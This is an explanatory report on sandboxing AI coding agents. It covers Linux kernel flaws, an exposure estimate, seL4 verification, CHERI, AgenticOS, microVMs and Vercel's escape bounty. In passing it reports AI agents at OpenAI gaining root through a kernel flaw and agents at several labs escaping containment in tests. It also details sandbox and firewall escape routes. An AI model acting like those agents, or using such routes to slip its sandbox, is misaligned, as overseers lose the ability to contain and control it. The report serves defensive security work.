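Copy Fail lay in the kernel's cryptographic code and affected almost every distribution released since 2017, according to SoylentNews' *Linux cryptographic code flaw offers fast route to root*. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, found it with help from the company's AI scanner. Its severity score was 7.8 out of 10. The greatest concern was for containers, machines shared by several customers, and build servers that run code from strangers. Theori also warned that the flaw might let code escape from a container. A computer that hosts a coding agent is in much the same position as those build servers.

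Linux distributions released patches at different speeds. By the start of May, Debian, Ubuntu and SUSE had issued fixes. Red Hat first said it would defer its fix, then changed its guidance and promised to patch promptly. Even after a distribution publishes a new kernel, a machine normally keeps running the old one until someone restarts it, and people are often reluctant to restart a server, or a computer where an agent is halfway through a long task.

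OECD's *AI Tools Uncover Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026), a machine-written entry of 12 May in the organisation's register of AI incidents, credits several AI tools, including Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak, with discovering Fragnesia. The flaw allowed an ordinary user to become root on all major distributions. As with Copy Fail, all of them were vulnerable because they build on the same kernel. A company that runs its agents on three different distributions therefore gains little protection against such flaws.

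Attackers don't need to discover a new flaw if a machine has an old kernel. SecurityWeek reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to gain root on one of the company's machines, and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA later added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

The number of published flaws has risen sharply. TechSpot (2026) describes a chart by the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman in which each Linux release between versions 6.9 and 6.19 fixed about 500 flaws with a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports roughly 1,200 for version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for version 7.2. Disclosures of new vulnerabilities also rose across all software, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google's threat intelligence group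 (The Indian Express, 2026).

These counts are a poor measure of danger. Linux's developers assign a CVE number to almost any fix that might affect security, and many of the flaws crash the machine at worst, require root access, or lie in drivers that few people use. A fourfold rise in numbered flaws could reflect a fourfold rise in flaws that attackers can use, or mostly more thorough reporting of minor bugs. An estimate of exposure therefore has to start with the flaws that attackers can use.

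### An estimate of exposure

Suppose that usable kernel flaws become public at an average rate of L a year, and that a machine's owner takes d days to install each fix, counted from the day the flaw becomes public. At any given moment, a flaw is open on that machine if it became public within the last d days. The expected number of open flaws is then Ld/365. If the flaws appear independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of none is exp(−Ld/365). The chance that at least one is open is therefore:

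1 − exp(−Ld/365)

With one usable flaw a month and two weeks to patch, L is 12 and d is 14. The expected number of open flaws is 0.46, and the chance of at least one is about 37%. Other values give these results:

| Usable flaws made public each year | Patched in 2 days | Patched in 14 days | Patched in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 14% | 48% |
| 12 | 6% | 37% | 86% |
| 100 | 42% | 98% | almost 100% |

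The figure of 12 flaws a year is an assumption, but it isn't especially high. Three widely reported flaws in two months is a rate of 18 a year, though that period was unusually bad. By the time of OpenAI's research, Google's kernelCTF had accepted 26 previously unknown privilege escalations on a hardened kernel in 2026, a rate of about 31 a year. If all of those became public and worked on an ordinary machine, taking two weeks to patch would mean a 70% chance of exposure.

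The formula treats d as fixed, but it also holds for a varying delay if d is the average and the delay doesn't depend on when flaws appear. The assumption that flaws appear independently of each other is more doubtful. Researchers who read about one flaw look for others nearby, and a single update may fix a whole group. If the 12 flaws in a year came in four groups of three, the machine would be exposed 14% of the time instead of 37%, but an attacker would have three flaws to choose from each time.

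To compromise the kernel through an open flaw, an attacker must also run hostile code on the machine, have a working exploit, and be able to reach the flaw from inside the sandbox. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the 37% is therefore closer to an upper limit on q for an attacker who relies on published flaws. A seccomp filter that blocked access to four-fifths of those flaws would lower L from 12 to 2.4 and the chance of exposure to about 9%. Patching within three days would lower the chance of exposure by about as much.

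Flaws that aren't public add to the risk. If u is the chance that an attacker has a usable one, independent of the published flaws, the total becomes 1 − (1 − u) × exp(−Ld/365). With u at 10%, the estimate rises from 37% to 43%. For anyone who held OpenAI's results in mid-October, u was close to 100% on a stock desktop system, and the owner's patching speed hardly mattered. The estimate also leaves out flaws that let code escape from a virtual machine, such as PwnEscape and Januscape.

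The 37% applies to a single random moment, such as when an agent installs a malicious package that attempts an exploit only once. An attacker who can wait is much more likely to succeed. With 12 flaws a year, at least one will almost certainly become public that year, and an intruder with a lasting foothold can use it before the owner installs the fix. An agent that runs continuously and keeps its memory and tools from day to day gives hostile code that kind of foothold more easily than one that starts on a fresh machine for each task.

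In the hostile-kernel case, the estimate covers only an intruder who breaks in, since a server's operator doesn't need a flaw.

### Are the flaws running out?

The most hopeful reading of 2026 is that the kernel has a limited number of old flaws and AI is helping people remove them. On 8 November Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, wrote in his weekly update that "Fixes are now coming in faster than the new reports", and that this "sounds lovely if true". ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* describes his tone as cautious optimism.

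When maintainers fix flaws faster than new ones are reported, the backlog of known flaws shrinks. This is weaker evidence about how many unreported flaws remain, and the pace of reports depends partly on when finders choose to send them. OpenAI had by then disclosed 304 critical findings and planned to send the rest gradually so that maintainers could deal with the worst first. Some of the apparent progress may therefore be reversed when the next batch arrives.

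The overlap between OpenAI's findings and other people's allows a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish, releasing them, and checking what share of the next catch is marked. If OpenAI's agents and everyone else had searched independently, the 38% of OpenAI's flaws that others already knew about would suggest that others had found about 38% of all such flaws in the code the agents examined, leaving a large but finite number. But the searches probably weren't independent. Everyone tends to find the easy flaws, and several teams now use similar models, so the true share is probably lower and more flaws remain.

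The October run found far more flaws than the July run, even after three months of fixes, which implies that the July run had missed most of the flaws there. A stronger model next year may show that the October run did too. The agents also examined only 7% of the code, but they chose that part because ordinary users can reach it, so the other 93% probably contains far fewer usable flaws per line.

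Patches can also add flaws, because they are new code. Some early patches from OpenAI's system blocked the demonstration exploit but changed more than necessary or risked slowing the kernel. Human experts still review every patch before it goes to the maintainers. If they had to review patches faster than they could understand them, the patches would start to add flaws of their own.

Even if the stock of flaws is shrinking, exposure can rise for a while, because every flaw that someone finds and publishes adds to L. If L rises from 12 to 36, an owner who wants to stay at 37% must patch in under five days instead of 14. Owners who can't restart their machines that often will be worse off during the clean-up than before it, at least against attackers who rely on published flaws.

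Repeating the October run would help to settle the question. If OpenAI, or preferably someone independent, ran the same model with the same budget on a kernel from mid-2027 and found far fewer flaws, that would be good evidence that fewer remain to be found. If a stronger model found another thousand, that would show that the kernel had still contained them, but not how many were left.

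## Can a smaller or formally verified kernel remove the problem?

If a kernel is small enough, its developers can prove that the code does exactly what its specification describes, whereas finding and fixing flaws one by one can't show that none are left. The leading example is seL4, which a team in Sydney first proved correct in 2009. It has since run in autonomous aircraft and, from 2024, in mass-produced electric cars. Such a proof rules out mistakes in the code it covers, but the kernel can still be compromised in several other ways.

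### seL4's design

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that keeps in privileged mode only the functions that can't work anywhere else. Heiser (2026), one of its designers, puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines in an article for *IEEE Reliability Magazine*. Those lines provide threads, address spaces, calls and signals between programs, limits on processor time, and the handling of interrupts. File systems, network software and almost all device drivers run in ordinary mode as separate programs.

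The seL4 kernel stores capabilities in containers that programs cannot write to. Each capability refers to a single object, which can be as small as one page of memory or one channel between two programs. seL4 has no user accounts or access lists that could grant access instead, and this protects its programs from confused-deputy mistakes like the one in Hardy's compiler.

Memory works the same way. When the machine starts, the kernel gives its first program capabilities for all the free memory. A program that wants a new thread or page table must give the kernel some of its own memory to convert. A program can also derive capabilities with the same or fewer rights, pass them on, and later revoke them. A launcher could give an agent a fixed share of memory to divide among its tools. The agent could not get more by asking the kernel, because the kernel has no memory pool of its own to exhaust.

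### What the theorems establish

The 2009 proof relates two descriptions of the kernel. One, the abstract specification, describes what every system call does but not how the code does it. The other is the C code itself, in a form that the proof-checking program Isabelle/HOL can process.

Suppose the code is in state s, the specification is in a matching state σ, and one operation takes the code from s to s′. The proof shows that the specification then allows a step from σ to some state σ′ that matches s′. Since this is true of every operation, each run of the code corresponds to a run that the specification permits. Klein and colleagues call this theorem functional correctness. It also covers malicious programs, because they let the programs above the kernel do anything with the memory and registers those programs can reach. If the theorem's assumptions are true, no system call can crash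 the kernel, send it into an endless loop or overrun one of its buffers, however malformed the arguments.

Correct code can still implement a bad specification. Later proofs therefore established properties of the specification, which the code inherits, and extended the chain down to machine code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, from the organization that looks after the kernel, describes them:

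- Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authorization.
- Availability means that a program cannot interfere with another's access to its resources without authorization.
- Confidentiality, which the team proved in 2013, means that a program cannot learn another's data without authorization. If the system ran twice with different secrets, an unauthorized program would observe the same thing both times, apart from differences in timing.
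- Binary correctness means that the machine code behaves as the proof assumes the C code does. Users then don't have to trust the compiler, which is many times larger than seL4.

Functional correctness alone doesn't guarantee confidentiality. The 2009 specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run, so code that chose threads based on a secret would satisfy the specification and still reveal the secret. The confidentiality proof had to rule out such choices. Its guarantee applies between domains, which are groups of programs that take turns on the processor according to a schedule, but not between every pair of threads.

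### The cost of a proof

Klein and colleagues verified the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C with 200,000 lines of proof, about 23 for each line of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 and the rest spent on research and reusable tools. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The team estimated that a similar proof for another kernel would take six person-years.

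Before verification of the C code began in earnest, student projects and an adaptation to another processor had uncovered 16 defects. The proof uncovered another 144, or about 17 per thousand lines. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or missed updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. A small kernel without a proof is therefore still a risk, and Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in three commercial microkernel systems, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx.

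Verifying Linux this way would take an impractical amount of work. OpenAI's agents selected 2.8 million lines of Linux for their search, about 320 times as many as the 2009 seL4 proof covered. If effort grew in proportion to code size, a proof of those lines would take around 3,500 person-years. Heiser writes that effort actually grows with the square of the specification's size, so the proof would take more than a million person-years if the specification grew in proportion to the code. Splitting the code into independent modules would reduce that figure, as would better automation, since people wrote most of seL4's proof by hand. But the proof would also have to keep up with Linux's constant changes. In seL4, one change that affected less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to re-verify because it broke assumptions made throughout the kernel.

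This effort has given seL4 a defect record that no conventional kernel can match. According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the kernel's verified code since 2009. The developers track defects themselves, but they publish the code and proofs and openly report defects in the unverified parts.

### What an attacker gains if an assumption is false

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on which the theorems depend. Each would give an attacker something different if it were false:

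| Assumption | What it covers | What an attacker could gain if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware works as the model predicts | The processor and memory | Anything up to full control, for example if a memory fault alters a page table |
| The assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel | Another program's register contents, or code execution in privileged mode |
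| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | Stored copies of memory and of recent page-table lookups | Access to memory after the kernel has withdrawn it, or a crash |
| The boot code leaves the kernel in a sound state | About 1,200 lines that run before the proof applies | Rights that no program should have had, from the first moment |
| The kernel's own memory accesses behave normally | Conditions that people identified by hand, so they may have missed one | Corruption of kernel data, and possibly full control |
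| Devices do not misuse direct memory access | Disks, network cards and other devices that bypass the processor's page tables | Full control, if a device overwrites the kernel |
| The model includes every channel through which information can flow | Needed for confidentiality only | Secrets such as keys, but no ability to change data |

The Foundation knows that the last assumption is false. The proof covers information that passes through the kernel's stored data, but not through timing. For example, one program can infer another's activity from how long its own memory accesses take. An agent's code might recover a login key this way even though every theorem holds. Integrity doesn't depend on this assumption, so such a leak would not by itself let the code alter anything.

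Hardware has also failed to behave as expected, and seL4's proof does not cover a processor that violates its specification. In 2018 seL4's developers had to add defences on Intel-type processors against Meltdown and Spectre, two families of processor flaw that let programs read memory they should not see. Heiser also mentions Rowhammer, in which repeated access to some memory cells changes the contents of their neighbours.

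The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes two software flaws. The first, in cache management on 32-bit Arm processors, let a program with enough rights over memory crash the whole system. It was present in every earlier version, including the verified ones, because the proof assumed that code was correct. Systems built with seL4's two standard toolkits don't give their components those rights, which limited the exposure. The second flaw, in the code that switches between threads, let some threads overwrite another thread's register value.

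For the next version, 17.0.0, the developers audited code that the proofs don't cover in verified configurations. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting a number of the problems fixed in that release. The unproved parts of seL4 come to a few thousand lines, so reviewers, and attackers with similar tools, can search them much more thoroughly than they can search Linux.

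### Which processors have the proofs

A proof applies to one configuration of the kernel on one type of processor. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists them, and Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the verification project, announced the most recent additions. In late 2026 the position is as follows:

| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C code |
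|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, complete since August 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| 64-bit x86, used in most servers | Yes, except for an optimized path for common calls | No | No |

Binary correctness for 64-bit RISC-V is marked unclear because the seL4 Foundation claims it in a general statement but doesn't include it in the list of configurations. Properties can also vary between configurations for the same processor. For instance, the 32-bit Arm configurations that can host virtual machines have only the correctness proof.

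All of seL4's proofs are for a single processor core. A modern laptop has eight or more, so its owner must either leave most of them idle or run an unverified version of seL4. Heiser reports that a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core is in progress. None of the verified configurations covers the start-up code or the hardware that restricts devices' access to memory. Anyone who plans to run agents on seL4 should therefore first check which theorems apply to their machine, since none apply to a typical x86 server with many cores.

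### What a proof leaves open

The earlier form of a kernel guarantee was that property P holds if the hardware and the kernel both behave as specified. A proof makes the second condition much more credible. P now holds if the proof's assumptions are true and the system's designer has handed out capabilities in a way that supports P. If a is the chance that some assumption is false, and c is the chance that the designer handed out the wrong rights, then:

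chance that P fails ≤ a + c

This is true whether or not the two failures are independent. For a conventional kernel, the sum also includes a term, f, for mistakes in the kernel's code. Suppose f is 1%, a is 0.1% and c is 2%. A proof that removes f lowers the limit from 3.1% to 2.1%. Further work on the kernel can then reduce the risk very little, because nearly all the remaining risk is in the choice of rights.

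The theorems also don't describe what happens after an assumption fails. In the 2026 cases, the consequences ranged from one altered register to a crash of the whole machine. A verified kernel is less likely to fail, but it isn't designed to limit the damage if it does. An attacker who used a failure to run code in seL4's privileged mode would have as much control over the machine as one who had compromised a Linux kernel.

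The designer must still choose access rights correctly, because formal proofs, as the seL4 Foundation notes, "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". seL4's integrity theorem requires, for example, that the designer has not given two supposedly isolated programs write access to each other. On some configurations, a verified start-up program can set up the capabilities exactly as a written description specifies, but if the description is wrong, seL4 will enforce the wrong rights.

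### Drivers and file systems outside the kernel

A microkernel offers more than proof, and one further benefit is that it keeps drivers out of the kernel. In Linux, a flaw in a network driver can give an attacker control of the whole kernel, because the driver runs in privileged mode. In seL4, the driver runs as an ordinary program. An attacker who takes it over can control the network card and read, alter or drop its traffic, but has no capability for the disk or for other programs' memory. The attacker also couldn't read the contents of encrypted connections.

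The effect depends on which component the attacker compromises. Consider again the agent with one project folder and one permitted host:

| Compromised component | What the attacker gains | Restrictions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Network driver | Control of traffic through that network card | The folder rule and the separation of programs' memory |
| File system | Every file that this file system serves | The host rule and the separation of programs' memory |
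| Relay to the package server | Whatever network access the relay has | The folder rule and the separation of programs' memory |
| The microkernel | All of the above, and every program's memory | None on this machine |

A file system that serves the whole disk is part of the trusted computing base for the folder rule, whether it runs in kernel mode or user mode. Klein and colleagues make the same point about the software that allocates memory, which stays in the trusted computing base even after it moves out of the kernel. A designer can reduce the damage by running a separate file system for each agent, with access only to that agent's part of the disk. The component that divides the disk must then be correct, but it can be much smaller than a full file system.

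Small components are easier to write and check. Heiser describes LionsOS, a system built on seL4 from many separate modules, most of them under 500 lines. A second-year student wrote its driver for one network controller in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. Early experiments suggest that automatic tools could verify modules of this size. LionsOS is simple partly because its structure is fixed in advance, which suits a payment terminal better than a computer on which an agent installs new software every hour.

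All of this fails if a driver can use its device to reach the rest of memory. Many devices read and write physical memory directly, bypassing the processor's page tables, because this is faster. A hostile driver could make its device overwrite the kernel. The IOMMU, a hardware unit between devices and memory, protects against this by checking each device's accesses against a separate set of tables.

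For driver isolation to work, the IOMMU must restrict each device to the memory buffers it needs from the moment the device can first act, and the driver must not be able to change the IOMMU's tables. When the system takes a buffer back, it must remove the device's access and clear any cached copy of the old table entry before giving the memory to another program. Every device that can access memory must be behind the IOMMU, since one exception is enough to break the isolation. The seL4 Foundation requires developers to verify the drivers of such devices as well if the system has no IOMMU, but developers who use one depend on code and hardware that seL4's proofs don't yet cover.

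### CHERI and compartments within a kernel

CHERI, a project of the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, adds capabilities to the processor. An ordinary pointer is just a number that gives a location in memory, so an arithmetic mistake can make it refer to something else. A CHERI pointer also contains the limits of the area it may access and the permitted operations, such as reading or executing. The hardware keeps a hidden tag bit for each pointer and clears it if the program tampers with the pointer's contents. Instructions can derive a pointer with narrower limits or fewer permissions, but never a more powerful one.

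The program holds the capability itself, rather than an index to it as in Dennis and Van Horn's design, and the processor checks the capability on every access. Developers can therefore divide a program, or even a kernel, into compartments that share one address space. A network driver would receive pointers to its own data and to the few kernel functions it needs. An attacker who took over the driver could not use those pointers to reach the rest of the kernel's memory, even though the driver still ran in privileged mode.

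The evidence so far is strongest for memory errors. Microsoft's security team estimated in 2020 that CHERI, combined with other defences, would have stopped at least two-thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019. This was a paper assessment and did not test CHERI against attackers. Researchers have also proved that, in the design of Arm's experimental Morello processor, code cannot create capabilities more powerful than those it can reach. The proof covers the processor's specification, so a fault in a manufactured chip could still break the property. There is less evidence about dividing a large existing kernel into compartments, which requires developers to decide what each part needs and to rewrite the connections between parts.

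Some software must still hold powerful capabilities. The first code to run on a CHERI processor receives capabilities for all of memory and creates narrower ones for everything else. An attacker who takes over this code, or a part of the kernel that keeps such broad rights, gains those rights. The code that manages page tables also remains trusted, because a CHERI pointer limits which virtual addresses a program may use, but the page tables determine which physical memory those addresses refer to. CHERI can shrink the part of a kernel that everyone has to trust, but it requires new hardware that ordinary laptops and servers don't have.

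### AgenticOS: a kernel designed for agents

A microkernel offers none of the services a coding agent expects. seL4 has no file system or network software of its own, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Most agents need compilers, package managers and test programs written for Linux. A designer can either give agents a different way to work or run Linux on top of the verified kernel.

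*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new interface in which an agent never opens files, starts programs or creates network connections directly. Before starting, the agent would submit a manifest of what its task requires, and a program called Weaver would build an environment with only the corresponding functions, such as "fetch this type of data from this site". An agent that declared no need for the network would have no network function to call.

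Four layers would enforce this. At the bottom, a minimal kernel called the Ghost Kernel would allocate isolated memory, divide processor time and record which software the system loaded. It would accept no requests from agents. The Logic Shutter above it would compare each request with the manifest, and the Semantic Boundary Gateway would carry out approved requests and keep the passwords and tokens. The agent would run in the remaining layer, a restricted environment called a capsule. *AgenticOS* mentions CHERI as one way to build the capsules.

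AgenticOS's security argument depends heavily on the Ghost Kernel, which Zhao and colleagues assume is trustworthy. They write that developers could verify or intensively audit it, as seL4's developers did with their kernel. But they describe AgenticOS as a "conceptual architecture" and present no working system, measurements or proof. A kernel with fewer functions than seL4 might well be easier to verify, but the Ghost Kernel's small size is only a design goal until someone writes it. Even a small kernel can have many defects before verification, as seL4 did with 144.

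Their claim that the design structurally removes attacks through system calls is reasonable if its assumptions are true, because an agent can't attack an interface it can't reach. But much of the trust moves from the kernel to the Logic Shutter, which must interpret requests, track where data came from and apply policy. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it would be more complex than the kernel beneath it. An agent that got it to approve a harmful request could use someone's real credentials without touching the kernel. The design does address a problem that seL4 leaves to its users, since the Logic Shutter could stop an agent from sending a private document through a connection the agent is otherwise allowed to use.

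Coding agents are the hardest case for AgenticOS. Its proposed functions include RunUnitTest, but a project's tests are ordinary programs that can contain any code. Some component would have to run them, and many of the tests would need a normal Linux system. *AgenticOS* forbids arbitrary programs inside the capsule but doesn't explain how the component that runs the tests would be confined. Zhao and colleagues accept that existing software would not run unmodified, and suggest moving selected functions over gradually.

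### Linux as a guest on a verified kernel

The alternative is to run Linux in a virtual machine on seL4. The agent, its compiler and its package manager run on an ordinary Linux guest kernel, which controls only the memory and devices that seL4 has given to that virtual machine. Each virtual machine has its own small manager program, which runs in user mode. According to Heiser, a fault in that program can't break the isolation of the other virtual machines.

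The designer must put the important restrictions outside the guest. In the folder-and-host example, one program outside the virtual machine would hold only the project folder, and another would relay connections to the package server. The guest would receive one channel to each program. If the agent's code took over the guest kernel, it could remove every Landlock rule and seccomp filter inside the virtual machine, but it would still have no channel to another folder or host. Each outside program must handle hostile messages safely, so it belongs to the trusted computing base for the rule it enforces.

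The guest's own contents get no such protection. A compromised guest kernel can read the whole project folder and any token the agent keeps in memory, and can use the permitted channels as the agent would. To protect the user's login keys from the agent, a designer must keep them in another component that signs requests without revealing them.

The available proofs limit where this works. On 64-bit Arm, the verified configuration includes the features needed for virtual machines, so the new security theorems apply directly, though only on one core. There are no such theorems for x86, where seL4's support for virtual machines is unverified. Version 16.0.0 fixed a flaw in that support that allowed a guest to run code in the kernel's privileged mode, but only with the help of its manager program. An owner who chose seL4 for an x86 server because of its proofs would have been relying on code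 that the proofs did not cover.

Neutrality, a company that found and fixed an earlier crash in the same x86 code, is building a cloud platform called Atoll on seL4. The company aims to extend seL4's proofs to cover isolation between customers' virtual machines on ordinary server hardware. This would protect one customer's agent from another customer's compromised Linux, but it would not by itself protect either customer from the server's operator, who could load a modified kernel instead of the verified one.

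## Can a hypervisor contain a compromised kernel?

A hypervisor can contain a compromised guest kernel unless the attacker also finds an exploitable flaw in the host software or hardware that the guest can reach. Very few systems run agents on a verified hypervisor such as seL4. Most commercial agent platforms use KVM, the part of Linux that turns a Linux kernel into a hypervisor. Their security therefore depends on how much of the host's Linux code a hostile guest can reach and how often that code has flaws.

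### How a virtual machine confines its guest kernel

When a program runs under a guest kernel, the processor translates each of its memory addresses twice. The guest kernel's page table first converts the program's virtual address to what the guest treats as a physical address. A second-level table, which the hypervisor keeps, then converts that to a real location in the machine's memory.

Suppose the hypervisor gives a virtual machine four gigabytes of memory. The second-level page table then maps only those four gigabytes. An attacker who controls the guest kernel can rewrite every page table inside the guest, but no entry they write gives access to memory outside the four gigabytes. They can't edit the second-level table either, because the hypervisor stores that table outside the guest's memory.

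The guest kernel runs most of its instructions directly on the processor, in a restricted form of privileged mode. An exit occurs when, for example, the guest uses an address with no second-level entry or tries to operate a device. The processor stops the guest, saves its registers and passes control to the hypervisor, which handles the event and then resumes the guest. Exits are the guest's equivalent of system calls, and most are much simpler than a Linux system call.

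Devices are the complicated part. A guest needs a disk and a network card, so the host provides software that imitates them. To send a packet, the guest kernel puts it in shared memory, adds an entry to a queue and notifies the host, which reads the entry and forwards the packet. A hostile guest kernel can put anything in that queue, including false lengths and contradictory instructions, so the host must check every entry.

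On a Linux host, KVM virtualizes the processor and memory. An ordinary program called the virtual machine monitor emulates the devices, and the rest of the host kernel performs the actual disk and network operations. The consequences of a flaw depend on which of these contains it. An attacker who takes over the monitor controls one process, which the host kernel can still confine. A flaw in KVM or in the host's network code can give the attacker control of the host kernel, and with it every virtual machine on the server.

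### Containers, gVisor, microVMs and full virtual machines

gVisor confines code without giving it a Linux kernel of its own. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program written in Go that reimplements much of Linux's system-call interface. When the agent's code opens a file or starts a thread, the Sentry handles the call and makes only a limited set of requests to the host kernel. An attacker who takes over the Sentry is still inside a process with a strict seccomp filter. The drawbacks are slower system calls and some programs that don't run, because the Sentry doesn't reproduce all of Linux.

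Firecracker is the virtual machine monitor that Amazon wrote for microVMs. It offers the guest only a few simple devices, such as a disk, a network card and a serial port. QEMU, the usual monitor for full virtual machines, can emulate dozens of devices, including old hardware that few guests need.

| Design | Kernel that serves the agent's code | What an attacker must break to control the host | Host code within reach |
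|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's own | The host kernel | Most system calls, except those that seccomp blocks |
| gVisor | The Sentry, an ordinary program | The Sentry, then the host kernel | The limited system calls that the Sentry may make |
| Firecracker microVM | A guest Linux kernel | KVM or the host's network or disk code; or Firecracker, then its confinement | KVM, a few virtual devices, and the host code behind them |
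| Full virtual machine | A guest kernel of any kind | The same, with a larger monitor | KVM, many more virtual devices, and the host code behind them |

*Dirty Frag*, a sandbox vendor's comparison from May 2026, puts Firecracker at about 50,000 lines of code. QEMU has well over a million, although any one virtual machine uses only some of them. QEMU's extra devices add risk even when the workload doesn't need them. OtterSec's *From virtio-snd 0-Day to Hypervisor Escape* (2026) describes an escape from QEMU through its virtual sound card, which a coding agent wouldn't need.

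Both kinds of virtual machine protect the host from most of the flaws that undermined containers in 2026. Copy Fail, for example, let a program in one container alter data shared by every other container on the machine. E2B's *Not affected by Copy Fail* explains that each E2B sandbox has its own kernel in a Firecracker microVM, so an attacker who used the flaw would control only that guest and would need a separate escape to reach the host. E2B sells these sandboxes, but its reasoning holds for any flaw triggered by a system call, because guests can't make system calls to the host.

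On a typical Linux server, the guest can't call the host kernel, but the host kernel still handles the guest's packets. An escape found during a public challenge in 2026 went through that packet-handling code. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on macOS, argues that the host's kernel "is not reachable", so an attacker would have to escape through the virtual machine monitor. That overstates the separation on a typical Linux server.

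### Vercel's million-dollar challenge

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, also sells a sandbox for running code that AI agents write. On 18 August 2026 it opened a two-week contest offering up to $1 million to people who could break out of the sandbox. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* reports that chief executive Guillermo Rauch presented the contest as a response to the incidents in which agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped containment during tests.

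Vercel (2026) says it rents whole physical servers from Amazon's EC2 service and gives each sandbox its own Firecracker microVM. The customer's code runs in a Linux container inside that microVM, but Vercel treats the container as a convenience for developers and doesn't rely on it for security. In its threat model, Vercel assumes that the code is hostile, has root in the container and fully controls the guest kernel.

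Vercel enforces its network rules on the host, so an agent that takes over the guest kernel can't remove them. A firewall there intercepts outgoing connections and address lookups and checks them against the sites and address ranges the customer has allowed. The firewall can also add credentials to outgoing requests, so the credentials never enter the microVM.

The contest covered both the microVM and the firewall. Participants could try to reach or crash the host or another customer's sandbox. They could also try to bypass the firewall without breaking the microVM, for example by sending data to a forbidden destination. Escaping from the container into the guest kernel earned nothing. Vercel paid between $1,000 and $50,000 per report, with the maximum for flaws that let an attacker read or modify another customer's data, and it required a live demonstration.

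Before the contest, Vercel's chief technology officer had an open-weight AI model without safeguards try to break out of the sandbox. The model mapped the guest kernel, built a virtual machine to test ideas and wrote a program to search for crashes, but it didn't escape.

The main result became public on 3 October, when Rauch said the contest had uncovered a previously unknown flaw in KVM, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found the flaw. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026) reports that he received the full $50,000 and that the award notice described an escape from the microVM to the host that let an attacker read and modify other customers' data and run code in their sandboxes. The flaw later proved to be in a different part of Linux.

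Vercel had promised to publish the techniques and fixes from the contest, but its *Security Bulletins* had no entry on the contest or on Yibelo's flaw as of 23 November. Rauch's confirmation is evidence that at least one participant broke the sandbox. It doesn't include how many others tried, how many succeeded or how much of the $1 million Vercel paid, so it provides little evidence of how well the design withstood the other attacks.

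In October, a startup called AIR reported a way to get data past Vercel's network filter without leaving the virtual machine (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*).

### PwnEscape

Yibelo named the flaw PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999). It lay in the host kernel's IPv4 code, on the path that packets from a guest take to the network. Neither Firecracker nor KVM contained it. According to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*, the flaw let a guest read parts of the host's memory, and Yibelo also reported controlled changes to the host kernel's memory. A follow-up demonstration ran code as root on the host.

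Firecracker's small size gives a guest fewer places to attack it, but the trusted computing base for a microVM on Linux still includes the host's whole kernel. Auditing every line of Firecracker would therefore not have revealed PwnEscape. Some full virtual machines have an advantage in this respect. Google Project Zero's *Thinking Outside the Box* (2025) explains that QEMU and VirtualBox can process guest packets with Slirp, a network library that runs in an ordinary host process. A parsing flaw in Slirp initially gives an attacker control of that process rather than the host kernel, although other researchers have used such flaws as one step of a full escape.

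iTnews reasonably objects that Yibelo's demonstration ran Firecracker directly as root, without the jailer that production systems are supposed to use. The jailer is a launcher that takes away Firecracker's root privileges and confines it with namespaces, a restricted view of the file system and a seccomp filter. With the jailer, an attacker who managed to run code in the Firecracker process would have had far less access to the host.

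But the host kernel enforces the jailer's restrictions, and an attacker who can write freely to that kernel's memory can remove them. The objection is therefore strong only if PwnEscape limits the attacker to a few particular changes to kernel memory. Yibelo, as quoted by Cybernews, mentions "selected" writes, which may or may not mean such a limit. Vercel decided to pay the maximum, and its rules required a demonstration against its production service, which suggests that the attack worked there too. Vercel didn't say in its announcement whether its sandboxes use the jailer.

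Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said in a bulletin of 15 October that its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were unaffected. Lambda and Fargate run on Firecracker, so using Firecracker didn't by itself make a service vulnerable. This is consistent with Vercel's confirmation, because a company that rents a whole physical server from EC2 chooses its own host kernel. AWS told operators who run KVM themselves to patch the host kernel and restart, and listed Linux versions 4.4 to 6.18 as affected. Those operators' customers could do nothing from inside their virtual machines.

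Linux's developers merged a fix on 14 October, but SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing some updates at the end of the month. Keeping the flaw's details secret gave little protection in the meantime. Adel Ka, a security engineer at Perplexity AI, said he had rediscovered the flaw with an AI assistant in under two hours after seeing a screenshot of the bounty notice. Cybernews found no confirmed attacks.

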